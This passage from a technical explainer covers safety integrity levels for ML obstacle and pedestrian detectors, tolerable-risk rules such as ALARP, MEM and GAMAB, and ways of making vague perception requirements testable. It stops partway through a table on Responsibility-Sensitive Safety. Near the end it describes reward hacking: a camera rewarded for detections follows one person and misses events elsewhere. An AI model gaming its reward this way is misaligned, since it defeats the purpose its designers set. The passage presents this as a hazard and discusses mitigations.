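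With ten equally common classes, testers need 29 draws on average to see them all. Adding an eleventh class that comes up once in 1,000 draws raises the average to about 1,000, and testers need about 3,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing that class. An ordinary failure-free test follows the same 3 ÷ p rule, where p is the probability of the event per draw. Dividing inputs into classes helps testers see what they have covered, but it does not reduce the number of draws needed to find something rare.

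Peleska and colleagues tried their method of finding classes only on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed in 2023. The 4 percent figure is therefore a plausible assumption about current technology, not a measurement of this detector.

### The assumption behind the result

The calculation multiplies six miss rates, which is valid only if the channels miss obstacles independently. The researchers address one obvious shared cause of misses, bad weather. They expect at least one channel to detect that fog or snow has ruined its images and to report a fault, which stops the train.

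The proposed check for the remaining misses uses a chi-squared test, a standard statistical test for whether two quantities are related. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that led each channel to its result. One channel may have recognised a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. The test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If they are not, developers retrain the network or change its structure.

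This test examines the channels' reasons rather than their misses. Two channels can use different parts of the image and still both fail on an obstacle that is hard to see. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard, perhaps because it is small or dark, and each channel misses 31 percent of the hard obstacles and 1 percent of the others. The average is still 4 percent. Suppose also that the channels are completely independent within each group. All six then miss the same obstacle with a probability of

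0.1 × 0.31⁶ + 0.9 × 0.01⁶ = 0.000089.

With two obstacles a day, this is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which would put the system in the SIL 1 band. The failure rate would be more than 20,000 times the calculated one, although no channel had become worse on average.

The system can fail the SIL 3 target even if very few of the channels' misses share a cause. The target allows the whole system to miss one obstacle in 830,000, while each channel misses one in 25. The system would therefore fail if more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses had a cause that made all six channels miss. Testers could look for such causes by showing obstacles to the complete system, but they would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss to be 95 percent confident that it meets the target.

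The model may underestimate the detector's performance because it treats each obstacle as a single request, although a channel might process about ten images a second as the train approaches. A later image could correct an earlier miss if the train still has room to brake.

Peleska and colleagues conclude that such a system is certifiable today. They acknowledge that the European railway standards accept this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults. They would therefore also use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as built but not well enough. These standards allow developers to include a network's remaining errors in the risk analysis. Applying the standards does not make the errors independent, so the calculated 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is better understood as the design's best case than as a prediction.

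### The safe.trAIn project

The German research project safe.trAIn worked on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. The project considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). This target is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 and allows about 8,000 times as many missed obstacles as the target in the freight train study.

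The two targets come from different risk analyses for different trains, and Thomas and Conrad report that such analyses partly disagree. Some of them compare the system with a human driver, which is a less demanding benchmark than many people assume. A recent study found that drivers can avoid only about 30 percent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

Redundancy can meet a 1 percent limit with much less independence between channels. A module with two channels that each miss 4 percent of obstacles would miss 0.53 percent if a tenth of the misses had a shared cause. With the hard obstacles described above, it would miss 0.97 percent, just within the limit. Testers could also check the complete module directly by showing that it misses none of about 300 independent obstacles.

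Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only a low level of integrity, even with careful work on its data and tests. They discuss, for example, dividing a train's operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own requirements and test cases. For higher levels, they recommend pairing learned components with conventional ones, combining dissimilar networks and monitoring the system in operation. They also suggest checking the system's results against maps and position data.

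safe.trAIn's safety case relies on such redundancy together with adapted development processes, an understanding of why the network behaves as it does, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. The hard part is connecting the evidence to the claim. A test might show, for example, that a network's detection rate falls by three percentage points in simulated rain, while the safety case has to claim that the train is safe enough.

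Zeller and Schnitzer describe how the project tried to bridge this gap with a catalogue of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of AI that could make a system unsafe. They include inaccurate labels, a poor choice of model, lack of robustness and an inadequate description of the operating conditions. For each concern, the developers work in steps:

1. They adapt the concern to the train and divide it into more concrete goals. Lack of robustness, for instance, includes poor performance in fog or heavy rain.
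2. They turn each goal into a requirement that someone can verify, usually with a metric and a threshold.
3. They assign the requirement to a stage of development, where a test, review or document provides the evidence.

Much of this evidence comes from an automated process, so developers can produce it again after retraining the network.

The thresholds are the weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that a concern's effect on the safety of the whole train may be impossible to determine clearly, so a team of railway, safety and AI experts has to judge what is sufficient. If the experts allow a loss of three percentage points in rain, nobody can calculate how much this adds to the 1 percent. Meeting every threshold makes it less likely that developers have overlooked a known problem, but it does not produce a failure probability. The catalogue may also be incomplete.

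The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns: differences between synthetic and real data, unreliable behaviour in rare situations, uncertainty, and changes in the data during operation. Suitable methods for rare situations were lacking. Methods for changing data exist, but the project had not applied them to the train.

These gaps also weaken the case for redundancy, because unusual situations and changed conditions are likely to affect several channels at once. For example, if developers train and test every channel on simulated scenes without a low winter sun, the channels may agree in every test but all miss the same person when the sun is low.

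## Turning "tolerable risk" into a number

The freight train study and safe.trAIn set very different limits on missed obstacles. Testing the detectors cannot show which limit is right, because both depend on how much risk people are prepared to tolerate. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It does not specify how much risk that is.

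The SIL depends on the number chosen. If the operator of the chemical reactor tolerated ten times as many overpressures, the shutdown function would need only SIL 2 instead of SIL 3. If the operator tolerated a tenth as many, it would need SIL 4. According to DNV's *Risk criteria*, technical advice can guide an organisation's choice of numerical limits but cannot determine it.

In everyday speech, "safe" often means free of any risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, call this an absolute notion of safety and contrast it with the relative notion engineers use, which allows some risk to remain. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, list other possible meanings for AI. A system might count as safe if it does more good than harm, if it does less harm than the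 system it replaces, or even if it has the potential to do less harm in future. Engineers already have numerical rules for some of these ideas.

### Three established rules

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The country's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the limits, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019) traces this test of "gross disproportion" to a court case from the 1940s.

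The limits vary. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) cites an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the risk of dying on the road, and a lower limit of 10⁻⁷, about the risk of being struck by lightning. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* gives an example for workers with limits of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵.

Suppose a new guard would cut the annual risk of death for each of ten workers from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ over 20 years. On average, it would prevent 0.01 deaths. Norway's transport sector values a prevented death at about 25 million kroner, which makes the guard worth 250,000 kroner. HSE multiplies the benefit by ten when the risk is close to the upper limit. With that factor, the employer could refuse the guard only if it cost more than 2.5 million kroner.

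The 61508 Association also asks whether the usual way of determining a SIL is ALARP. Engineers often design a plant that is not safe enough and then calculate which safety functions to add. By then, they may have missed the chance to choose a safer process.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a German rule for transport systems, starts from the death rate of the age group with the lowest risk, children between about 5 and 15. A new system must not raise that rate significantly. The railway standard EN 50126 allows one system to add at most a twentieth of the rate, because people encounter several technical systems. With the traditional baseline of 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Child mortality has since fallen, and Junietz and colleagues use newer figures to get a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is four times stricter.

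The French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. The rule sets no numerical limit, so analysts have to find a comparable system and measure its risk. "Globally" means the new system may be worse in some respects if it makes up for this in others.

### Positive risk balance

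In 2017, a German government ethics commission set a stricter standard for automated vehicles than GAMAB. It concluded that licensing them is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks.

The result depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. Accident statistics include drunk and tired drivers, but the UN and EU rules refer to a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues found that Germany's regulation contradicts itself. One passage requires the vehicle not to exceed the usual risk of local traffic, and another requires it to be safer than human-driven vehicles.

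The European Union requires manufacturers to affirm that an automated driving system is free from unreasonable risks. Its regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example of a limit. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains that this figure comes from general accident data and does not reflect how well careful drivers perform. Manufacturers may also choose a different measure, such as injuries or collisions, so a vehicle could meet the limit on deaths while causing more injuries than human drivers do.

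The result of the comparison also depends on when it is made. In aviation, each new generation of aircraft at first had more fatal accidents per flight than the existing fleet, but after five to ten years it had the fewest. Junietz and colleagues expect that automated cars may follow the same pattern and would tolerate some extra risk at the start, because some faults are discovered only in real traffic. As with bootstrapping, the first users would bear the extra risk.

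### One car, four levels

Junietz and colleagues apply the rules to a system that drives on German motorways. They assume 4,000 km a year at an average of 100 km/h, or 40 hours of driving. MEM allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year, or 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of driving. For GAMAB, their figures imply that human drivers have about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per kilometre, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

To convert these limits into SILs, suppose that one function does all the driving and that each of its dangerous failures kills one person.

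| Rule | Deaths per year | Deaths per hour of driving | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper limit | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| GAMAB | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| MEM, newer mortality figures | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| ALARP, lower limit | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

GAMAB gives SIL 2 and MEM gives SIL 3, although their limits differ only by a factor of 2.4, because the boundary between the two levels, 10⁻⁷ per hour, lies between those limits. The EU's example limit is also 10⁻⁷ per hour. With the older MEM limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, both rules would give SIL 2.

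The gap grows for people who drive more. For someone who spends 400 hours a year on the motorway, MEM allows only 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which requires SIL 4. GAMAB still requires only SIL 2, because it compares the car with human drivers over the same distance.

In practice, many dangerous failures would not kill anyone. If only one in ten did, every row of the table would drop by one level, but GAMAB and MEM would still give different results. Carmakers also use ASILs, which do not start from a tolerable frequency, so the table compares the rules and does not set a requirement for a real car.

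### What a single total hides

People accept very different risks depending on their situation. Junietz and colleagues summarise research, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, that put the accepted risk of death at about 10⁻⁶ a year for involuntary risks, 10⁻⁵ at work, and as much as 10⁻² for voluntary activities such as dangerous sports. They therefore propose separate limits for the users of automated cars, for other people on the road and for society as a whole.

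The other limits are necessary because the limit for society allows the total number of fatal accidents to rise slightly while automated cars are being introduced. If these cars made up 1 percent of traffic, they could have about seven times as many fatal accidents per kilometre as human drivers and still meet it. The limit for users, about 1.4 times the human rate, rules this out.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object more generally to judging safety by a net total. They imagine automated vehicles that halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people were killed before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would be killed afterwards, including 40 pedestrians. Such vehicles would satisfy GAMAB and have a positive risk balance, even though they would mainly protect people in cars while putting pedestrians in more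 danger.

A total also leaves out whether the vehicle broke the law. One carmaker had to recall a system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen suppose a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions enough to improve safety overall. The system would still automate a traffic offence, and if it hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the manufacturer could be liable for negligence.

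Other harms don't show up in crash statistics. A robotaxi that stops in its lane when it encounters a situation it can't handle lowers its own risk of a crash but may block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and 11 of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints. One of these would normally be a sufficiently low overall risk. Others could cap the risk faced by a particular group, forbid traffic offences or require a car to clear the lane for a fire engine. They would also widen the definition of risk to include patterns of losses, such as repeated accidents in one district, and how much the consequences matter to the people affected.

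### When constraints conflict

A list of constraints gives a clear answer as long as a design can meet all of them, but constraints can conflict. If a robotaxi has stopped because it cannot tell what is around it and a fire engine comes up behind, one constraint requires it to clear the lane and another forbids it to move blindly. The second constraint is meant to prevent accidents like one Koopman and Widen describe, in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over.

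In such a conflict, the car is not acceptably safe under the definition, but the definition does not specify which constraint engineers should give up. Germany's regulation for automated vehicles has this problem because it requires that they neither impair traffic safety or flow nor endanger anyone. Nolte and colleagues consider it impossible to guarantee both, because a very cautious car holds up traffic and any moving car poses some risk. They argue that parts of the regulation, read literally, would prohibit automated vehicles altogether.

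Nolte and colleagues agree that physical harm is too narrow a basis for defining risk, but they argue that existing definitions already allow for other kinds of harm and that the new definitions' broader term, "loss", mainly moves the complexity elsewhere. They would define harm as a violation of what the people affected value, such as health or mobility, and they point out that people can rank values by importance. For example, when the vehicle cannot avoid causing some harm, German law requires it to give the highest priority to protecting human life.

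Safety targets don't always need to be ranked. Junietz and colleagues propose three limits on fatal accidents per kilometre, so a car that meets the strictest limit also meets the other two. Lawfulness can also be expressed as a rate. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, a vehicle travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Once someone has decided what "acceptably low" means, engineers could work towards that target as they do towards a SIL. But if reducing offences increases injuries, and no design meets both targets, someone still has to decide which target matters more.

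### Whether "safe" needs a failure criterion

All these rules assume that people know which events to count. David Manheim argues in the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that people often don't know this for AI. Testing a product's safety means checking it against requirements it could fail to meet. A metal rod, for example, may be rated for a certain load and temperature range, and it fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Language models have no comparable list of what they must and must not do, or of where people must not use them.

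Manheim concludes that checking a model's safety is meaningless without a standard, and that a model released without clearly stated and verified uses is unsafe. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can say what would make a model unsafe, calling it unsafe is as meaningless as calling it safe.

Several readers objected that safety does not depend on a standard. A rod in a car is just as strong without a written standard, although using it without one would be foolish. People can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, even though no standard for bears exists. Almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99 percent of life on Earth. Another reader pointed out that outside testers had tried and failed to make OpenAI's GPT-4 do certain dangerous things, which is at least some evidence that it is unlikely to do them.

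In response, Manheim accepted that things can be safe or unsafe regardless of what people know about them, and narrowed the argument to claims about safety. Nobody can meaningfully claim that a system is safe in some respect without some idea of what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that respect. This version holds up better, because the readers' examples all include a failure that people would recognise, such as a broken rod or a mauled hiker. The idea can be vague, but then the claim is too, and nobody can put a reliable failure rate on it.

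One reader argued that only applications of models can be unsafe, not the models themselves. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly holds that the hazards of a critical system lie in its surroundings, so its safety can only be discussed together with them. The US aviation regulator accordingly certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. On this view, a failure criterion for a language model has to come from its use. If the model advises nurses, for instance, the criterion could be based on the harm that a wrong dose could do.

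Another reader asked how anyone could judge a standard if "unsafe" had no meaning without one. Engineers write standards to achieve safety in the ordinary sense, and a standard that lets obviously dangerous products pass is a bad one. Likewise, people who reject a limit on total deaths because it would allow twice as many pedestrians to die are judging the limit against an idea of safety they already had.

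## From a vague requirement to one that can be tested

A limit on dangerous failures is of little use if engineers cannot agree on what counts as a failure. According to clause 8.4.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a vague specification is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of functional safety, because the specification determines what the safety function is. Suppose a carmaker tolerates one missed pedestrian in 10,000. If one tester counts a man crouching behind a parked car as a pedestrian and another does not, they will report different failure rates for the same network, and nobody will know which to compare with the limit.

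Vague specifications are common with AI because of the tasks people give it. According to the same clause, AI systems often work in conditions too complex for humans to fully analyse and describe. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers use machine learning because they cannot write clear requirements. For example, there is no rule for recognising pedestrians in photographs.

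A requirement can be tested without such a rule if it describes what is on the street instead of what is in the photograph. Testers who put a dummy on the road 40 metres ahead of the car know that it is there, even if they can't explain which patterns of pixels make it look like a person, so they can check whether the car brakes. They still have to agree on which situations to stage and which outcomes count as failures.

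### Where the looseness comes from

The requirement "detect pedestrians in time to brake" is imprecise in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. One is that "pedestrian" has borderline cases. A woman riding a kick scooter could count as a pedestrian or a rider, and more facts about her would not settle which. Engineers have to decide where to draw the line, and any line will separate people who are almost alike.

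Other cases are unforeseen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of language and illustrated it with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whoever wrote it may never have thought about roller skates or toy cars. Similarly, people who labelled street photographs before electric unicycles existed could not have decided whether someone riding one was a pedestrian. Engineers can't list such cases in advance, but they can choose a default, such as braking for any unknown object the size of a person.

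The meaning of a word also depends on context. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's objection to Hart that the wording of a rule never settles a case by itself. Fuller gave the example of a working military truck that people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but a rule against vehicles in the park may not have been meant to keep it out. Similarly, a city counting pedestrians might leave out a man in a wheelchair, but an emergency brake has to stop for him. The remedy is to state the purpose along with the definition.

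Sometimes a vague requirement lacks only a threshold. Researchers have defined levels of occlusion, meaning how much of a pedestrian is hidden, in broad, subjective and inconsistent ways, according to *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). That study tested seven detectors on pedestrians who were 0 to 99 percent hidden, and detection got worse as more of the person was hidden. "Partly hidden" becomes testable once someone picks a percentage, but they still have to justify that choice.

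Putting a number on a requirement does not settle disagreements about values. A car with a more sensitive pedestrian detector misses fewer people but also brakes needlessly more often, which can cause accidents. Engineers have to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian. Einarsson and colleagues propose ranking the harms of AI systems by both their severity and the number of people they reach. A social media feed that gives its users a poor body image could then count as catastrophic if it reaches millions. People could accept every figure in such a ranking and still reject the order. Requirements such as "keep a safe distance" and "do not deceive" are loose in the same ways.

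### Carnap's criteria for an exact definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a loose concept by a more exact one "explication". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, Carnap wanted people to begin by clarifying the old concept with examples and stating what they need the new one for. They could then judge the new concept by four criteria:

- Exactness: it has clear rules for its use.
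- Similarity: it preserves the intended uses of the old concept.
- Fruitfulness: it is useful in theories, for example in stating general laws.
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other criteria require.

All four criteria are matters of degree. For a safety requirement, exactness means that two testers reach the same verdict, and similarity means that the verdict matches what people were worried about. A definition is fruitful if engineers can connect it to a hazard analysis and a failure rate.

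Exactness and similarity often conflict. Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of a collection of street images. This subset contains pedestrians who are at least 65 percent visible and whose full figure would be at least 50 pixels tall. A computer can apply this definition without judgement, but *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. Adding "and anyone else the car might hit" would bring the definition closer to its purpose, but testers would again have to decide case by case who counts.

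Carnap allowed a new concept to differ considerably from the old one. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful for research. Safety engineers have less freedom to narrow a concept, because a car can still hit a person whom the developers' definition excludes. Brun (2016) distinguishes explication, which serves theory, from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons. Most safety requirements call for the second.

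The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, so nothing is lost if they disappear when someone states them precisely. This reply works less well for safety requirements, because the danger exists however the requirement is worded. If a requirement for emergency brakes covers only people who are standing, someone lying on the road is still in danger.

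Carnap held that a concept has no single correct explication and can have several for different purposes. A car could therefore use a broad definition of "pedestrian" for deciding when to slow down and a narrower one for emergency braking.

### The concept, its definition and the instrument

A concept can be well defined but poorly tested. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate definition from testing with a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured disputed concepts such as democracy. The framework starts with a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a word. From this, researchers choose an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. They then build instruments, such as labelling instructions and scoring rules, and use them to obtain measurements.

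Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and have annotators count these patterns in a chatbot's answers. If the patterns leave out common slurs, the definition is at fault, and better training for the annotators wouldn't solve the problem. Training would solve it if the annotators were overlooking comparisons to animals, because then the instrument is at fault.

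In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. This hides decisions from people who could have contributed to them. Wheelchair users, for example, can say whether a written definition of "pedestrian" includes them, but few could tell from a scoring program.

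Wallach and colleagues check a measurement with questions about validity from earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. They ask, for example, whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable to the people affected, whether they cover the whole concept, whether the results agree with other measures of it, and what happens when people use the results. The answers hold only for a particular purpose and population, so a test that is valid for motorways may not be valid for a street outside a school.

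Pedestrian detectors are usually tested on a set of images in which someone has marked each person with a box. The network draws its own boxes, and a program compares them with the marked ones. A common rule accepts a detection if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. If the network finds a person but its box overlaps too little with the marked one, the program records a missed pedestrian and a false detection, even though the car might have braked correctly.

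### Detecting pedestrians, in numbers

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) traces one such requirement from its initial wording to the test results. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car on country roads, and its developers warn against using it in a real one. A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network uses a camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not. The car has to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

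*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a specification for pedestrian detection should cover, including people's poses and clothing, how much of them is hidden, the lighting, the detection range and the timing. The table sorts SMIRK's requirements in a similar way.

| Question | SMIRK's answer | What it leaves out |
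|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | One upright person of any size or appearance | People sitting or lying on the road, and groups |
| At what distance? | Up to 80 m | People farther away |
| How late? | From four seconds before a collision, if car and person keep their speed and direction | Someone who suddenly turns and runs into the road |
| How much hidden? | No figure, although the data must include partly hidden people | Whether a person who is three-quarters hidden has to be found |
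| How often missed? | In at most 7% of images within 50 m | Whether the network keeps missing the same people |
| In which conditions? | Clear day, clean sensors, no other traffic, at most 70 km/h | Night, rain, and children behind parked cars |

The distance has to follow from the speed and the road. Feifel and colleagues calculate how far away a car has to detect a person in order to stop:

distance = v² ÷ (2 × μ × g) + v × t + 6 m.

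Here v is the speed, μ is the grip between tyres and road, g is 9.81 m/s² and t is a processing time of 0.4 seconds. The 6 metres are a safety margin plus the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. With a low grip of 0.3, and each term rounded up to a whole metre, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 22 metres. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, it needs 79 metres, close to SMIRK's limit of 80. With a grip of 0.7, as on a good dry road, 42 metres would be enough at the same speed. "In time to brake" can therefore mean 42 metres or 79, depending on the grip assumed.

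The limit of 7 percent has a weaker basis. SMIRK's developers took the matching accuracy of 93 percent from an example in a guideline on safety cases for machine learning and checked that it worked for their system, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. The limit also applies to individual images, and the car takes ten a second. If misses were independent, the network would miss a person in five images in a row less than twice in a million, but if it always missed the same people, it would never detect 7 percent of pedestrians.

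SMIRK's developers therefore added a rule for half-second sequences of five images. In 99 percent of these sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. Their test report applies a looser limit of 97 percent, and the network met both. The rule prevents long gaps in detection for most pedestrians, but the remaining 1 percent of sequences could all show the same kind of pedestrian.

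In the internal tests, the network missed pedestrians in 0.31 percent of images within 50 metres, far below the limit. The system met its requirement largely because the test data included few partly hidden pedestrians. They appeared in only 778 of the 139,526 test images, but the network missed 24 percent of them. These 185 misses made up almost nine-tenths of all 212 misses. If three in ten pedestrian images showed partly hidden people, the same network would miss about 7 percent overall.

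A detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) has the same weakness as SMIRK. It missed 27 percent of largely hidden pedestrians on real street images, compared with 3 percent of visible ones. A separate limit on misses for hidden pedestrians would expose the problem, but developers would first have to decide how hidden a person must be for a miss to be excusable.

SMIRK must also recognise people "irrespective of their appearance", but its images contain only eight simulated figures. The only child is a boy, the only construction worker is a man, and nobody uses a wheelchair. Passing such a narrow test therefore supports a much weaker claim than the one in the requirement.

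The results also show the trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless braking. SMIRK has a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. Within 80 metres, this network reduced false detections from 444 to 13 but increased missed pedestrians from 173 to 193. The developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but the easier one to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver has almost no chance to counteract sudden needless braking. Someone who expects drivers to be looking at their phones might give the 20 extra misses more weight.

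Regulators have to make the same choices. In 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, finalised a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Its pedestrian function must work in daylight and in darker conditions at night. Precise rules can also contain mistakes. Six months after the original rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test scenario for a partly hidden pedestrian crossing the road.

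### Using human vision as the reference

Developers can avoid some of these choices by using people who already do the task well as the standard. Hu and colleagues require that a change to an image not affect the network's recognition if it does not affect people's. To make this testable, they had to find out how much an image can change before people's recognition is affected.

The researchers altered photographs, some with a car and some without, in eight ways, including frost, blur, changed brightness and random noise. They scored each alteration with an image-quality formula. The score is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as visual information disappears. About 2,000 online participants then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each type of alteration, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and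 altered pictures, and five people judged each picture.

They used the answers to estimate the score at which human accuracy drops significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The requirement is then that the network must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with scores up to 0.84 as on the originals, which a program can check.

A companion requirement for consistency is that, within the range of changes where people keep giving the same answers, the network must keep its answers as reliably as it does under barely noticeable changes. Testers don't need to know the correct answers to check this. The ranges for the two requirements can differ greatly. When the researchers changed the contrast, people's accuracy held up to a score of 0.77, but their answers stayed consistent only up to 0.28.

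None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. For some, failing is weak evidence of poor quality. Under random noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent, a loss smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the measurement. Passing requires 95 percent confidence that there is no loss at all, so even a network that lost no accuracy would usually fail. Other losses were much larger. On a set of small, low-resolution pictures, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed.

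The networks also ranked differently on the two requirements. Of the seven networks tested on low-resolution pictures, one had the second-smallest loss of accuracy when the pictures were compressed but was the worst at keeping its answers. A developer who had checked only accuracy would have thought it one of the best.

The human reference replaces some arbitrary numbers with measured ones, but the measurements depend on how the experiment is designed. If participants had seen each picture for a full second, they would probably have recognised more cars, and the requirement would have been stricter. The thresholds also apply only to images similar to those tested. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the low-resolution ones.

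More seriously, the accuracy requirement only compares a network's accuracy on altered pictures with its accuracy on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes despite recognising only one in three pictures of each kind. Developers therefore also need to set a minimum accuracy on the originals. None of the eight alterations hides part of the object, so the method as tested would not have revealed SMIRK's main weakness. The method also sets no requirement for situations where people fail. For instance, a system only as good as a train driver would still be unable to avoid most collisions with obstacles.

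### When developers optimise against the definition

Any definition leaves something out, and the omission matters more once developers use the definition as a target. Suppose a test area contains 900 pedestrians who count under the definition and 100 who are excluded because they are too hidden. One version of a network misses 45 of the first group and 30 of the second. After further training, it misses 36 of the first and 60 of the second. Its official miss rate has improved from 5 to 4 percent, but it now misses 96 people instead of 75. This can happen without anyone cheating, because training and selection favour whatever improves the score, and the score excludes the hidden pedestrians.

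The 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained show a milder form of this effect. They trained four designs 11 times each and kept the version from each run that scored best on the "reasonable" subset. They then tested these detectors on clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h. The design that ranked second on the usual benchmark came last on this test, and the one that ranked last on the benchmark came second. Distant people dominate the benchmark, so a detector can gain more by finding a distant pedestrian than by finding someone in front of the car.

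The replacement also has a gap, because it counts only clearly visible people as safety-critical. A child ten metres away who is mostly hidden by a parked car falls into a different category. Developers who selected detectors by the new score alone would have no incentive to choose ones that find that child.

A system that learns from rewards can exploit a definition more directly. TR 5469 describes a camera that sweeps an area and receives a reward for detecting people. The camera could get the most reward by constantly following one person, and it would then miss critical events elsewhere. The designers wanted it to watch the whole area, but they rewarded detections because these were easier to count.

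TR 5469 suggests having an independent system verify the camera's rewards, or training a separate reward function directly on the desired outcome. Both add a second definition that is harder to exploit. The designers still have to express "watch the whole area" in a form that the checking system can apply, for example as a maximum time that any part may go unobserved.

Developers can also withhold part of the test from the people and programs that optimise the system. SMIRK's developers used three of their eight simulated figures for training and saved the child figure for the final, independent test. In most of the false detections that remained in that test, the network had drawn a badly fitting box around a distant child. If the developers retrain the network on children, they will need another unfamiliar figure for the next test.

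## A formal definition of safe driving

"Keep a safe distance" is as loose a requirement as "detect pedestrians in time to brake". The most developed attempt to make it exact is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS expresses one interpretation of that duty mathematically.

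Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) addresses a problem that functional safety does not cover. A car whose hardware and software work exactly as designed can still crash if its designers gave it bad rules for deciding when to pull out or brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the safety of such decisions nominal safety. They wanted a definition that matches people's judgement of who is at fault, still allows a car to make progress in traffic, and lets engineers prove that a car complies.

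### Five rules

RSS consists of five common-sense rules, each with a formal counterpart.

| Informal rule | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|
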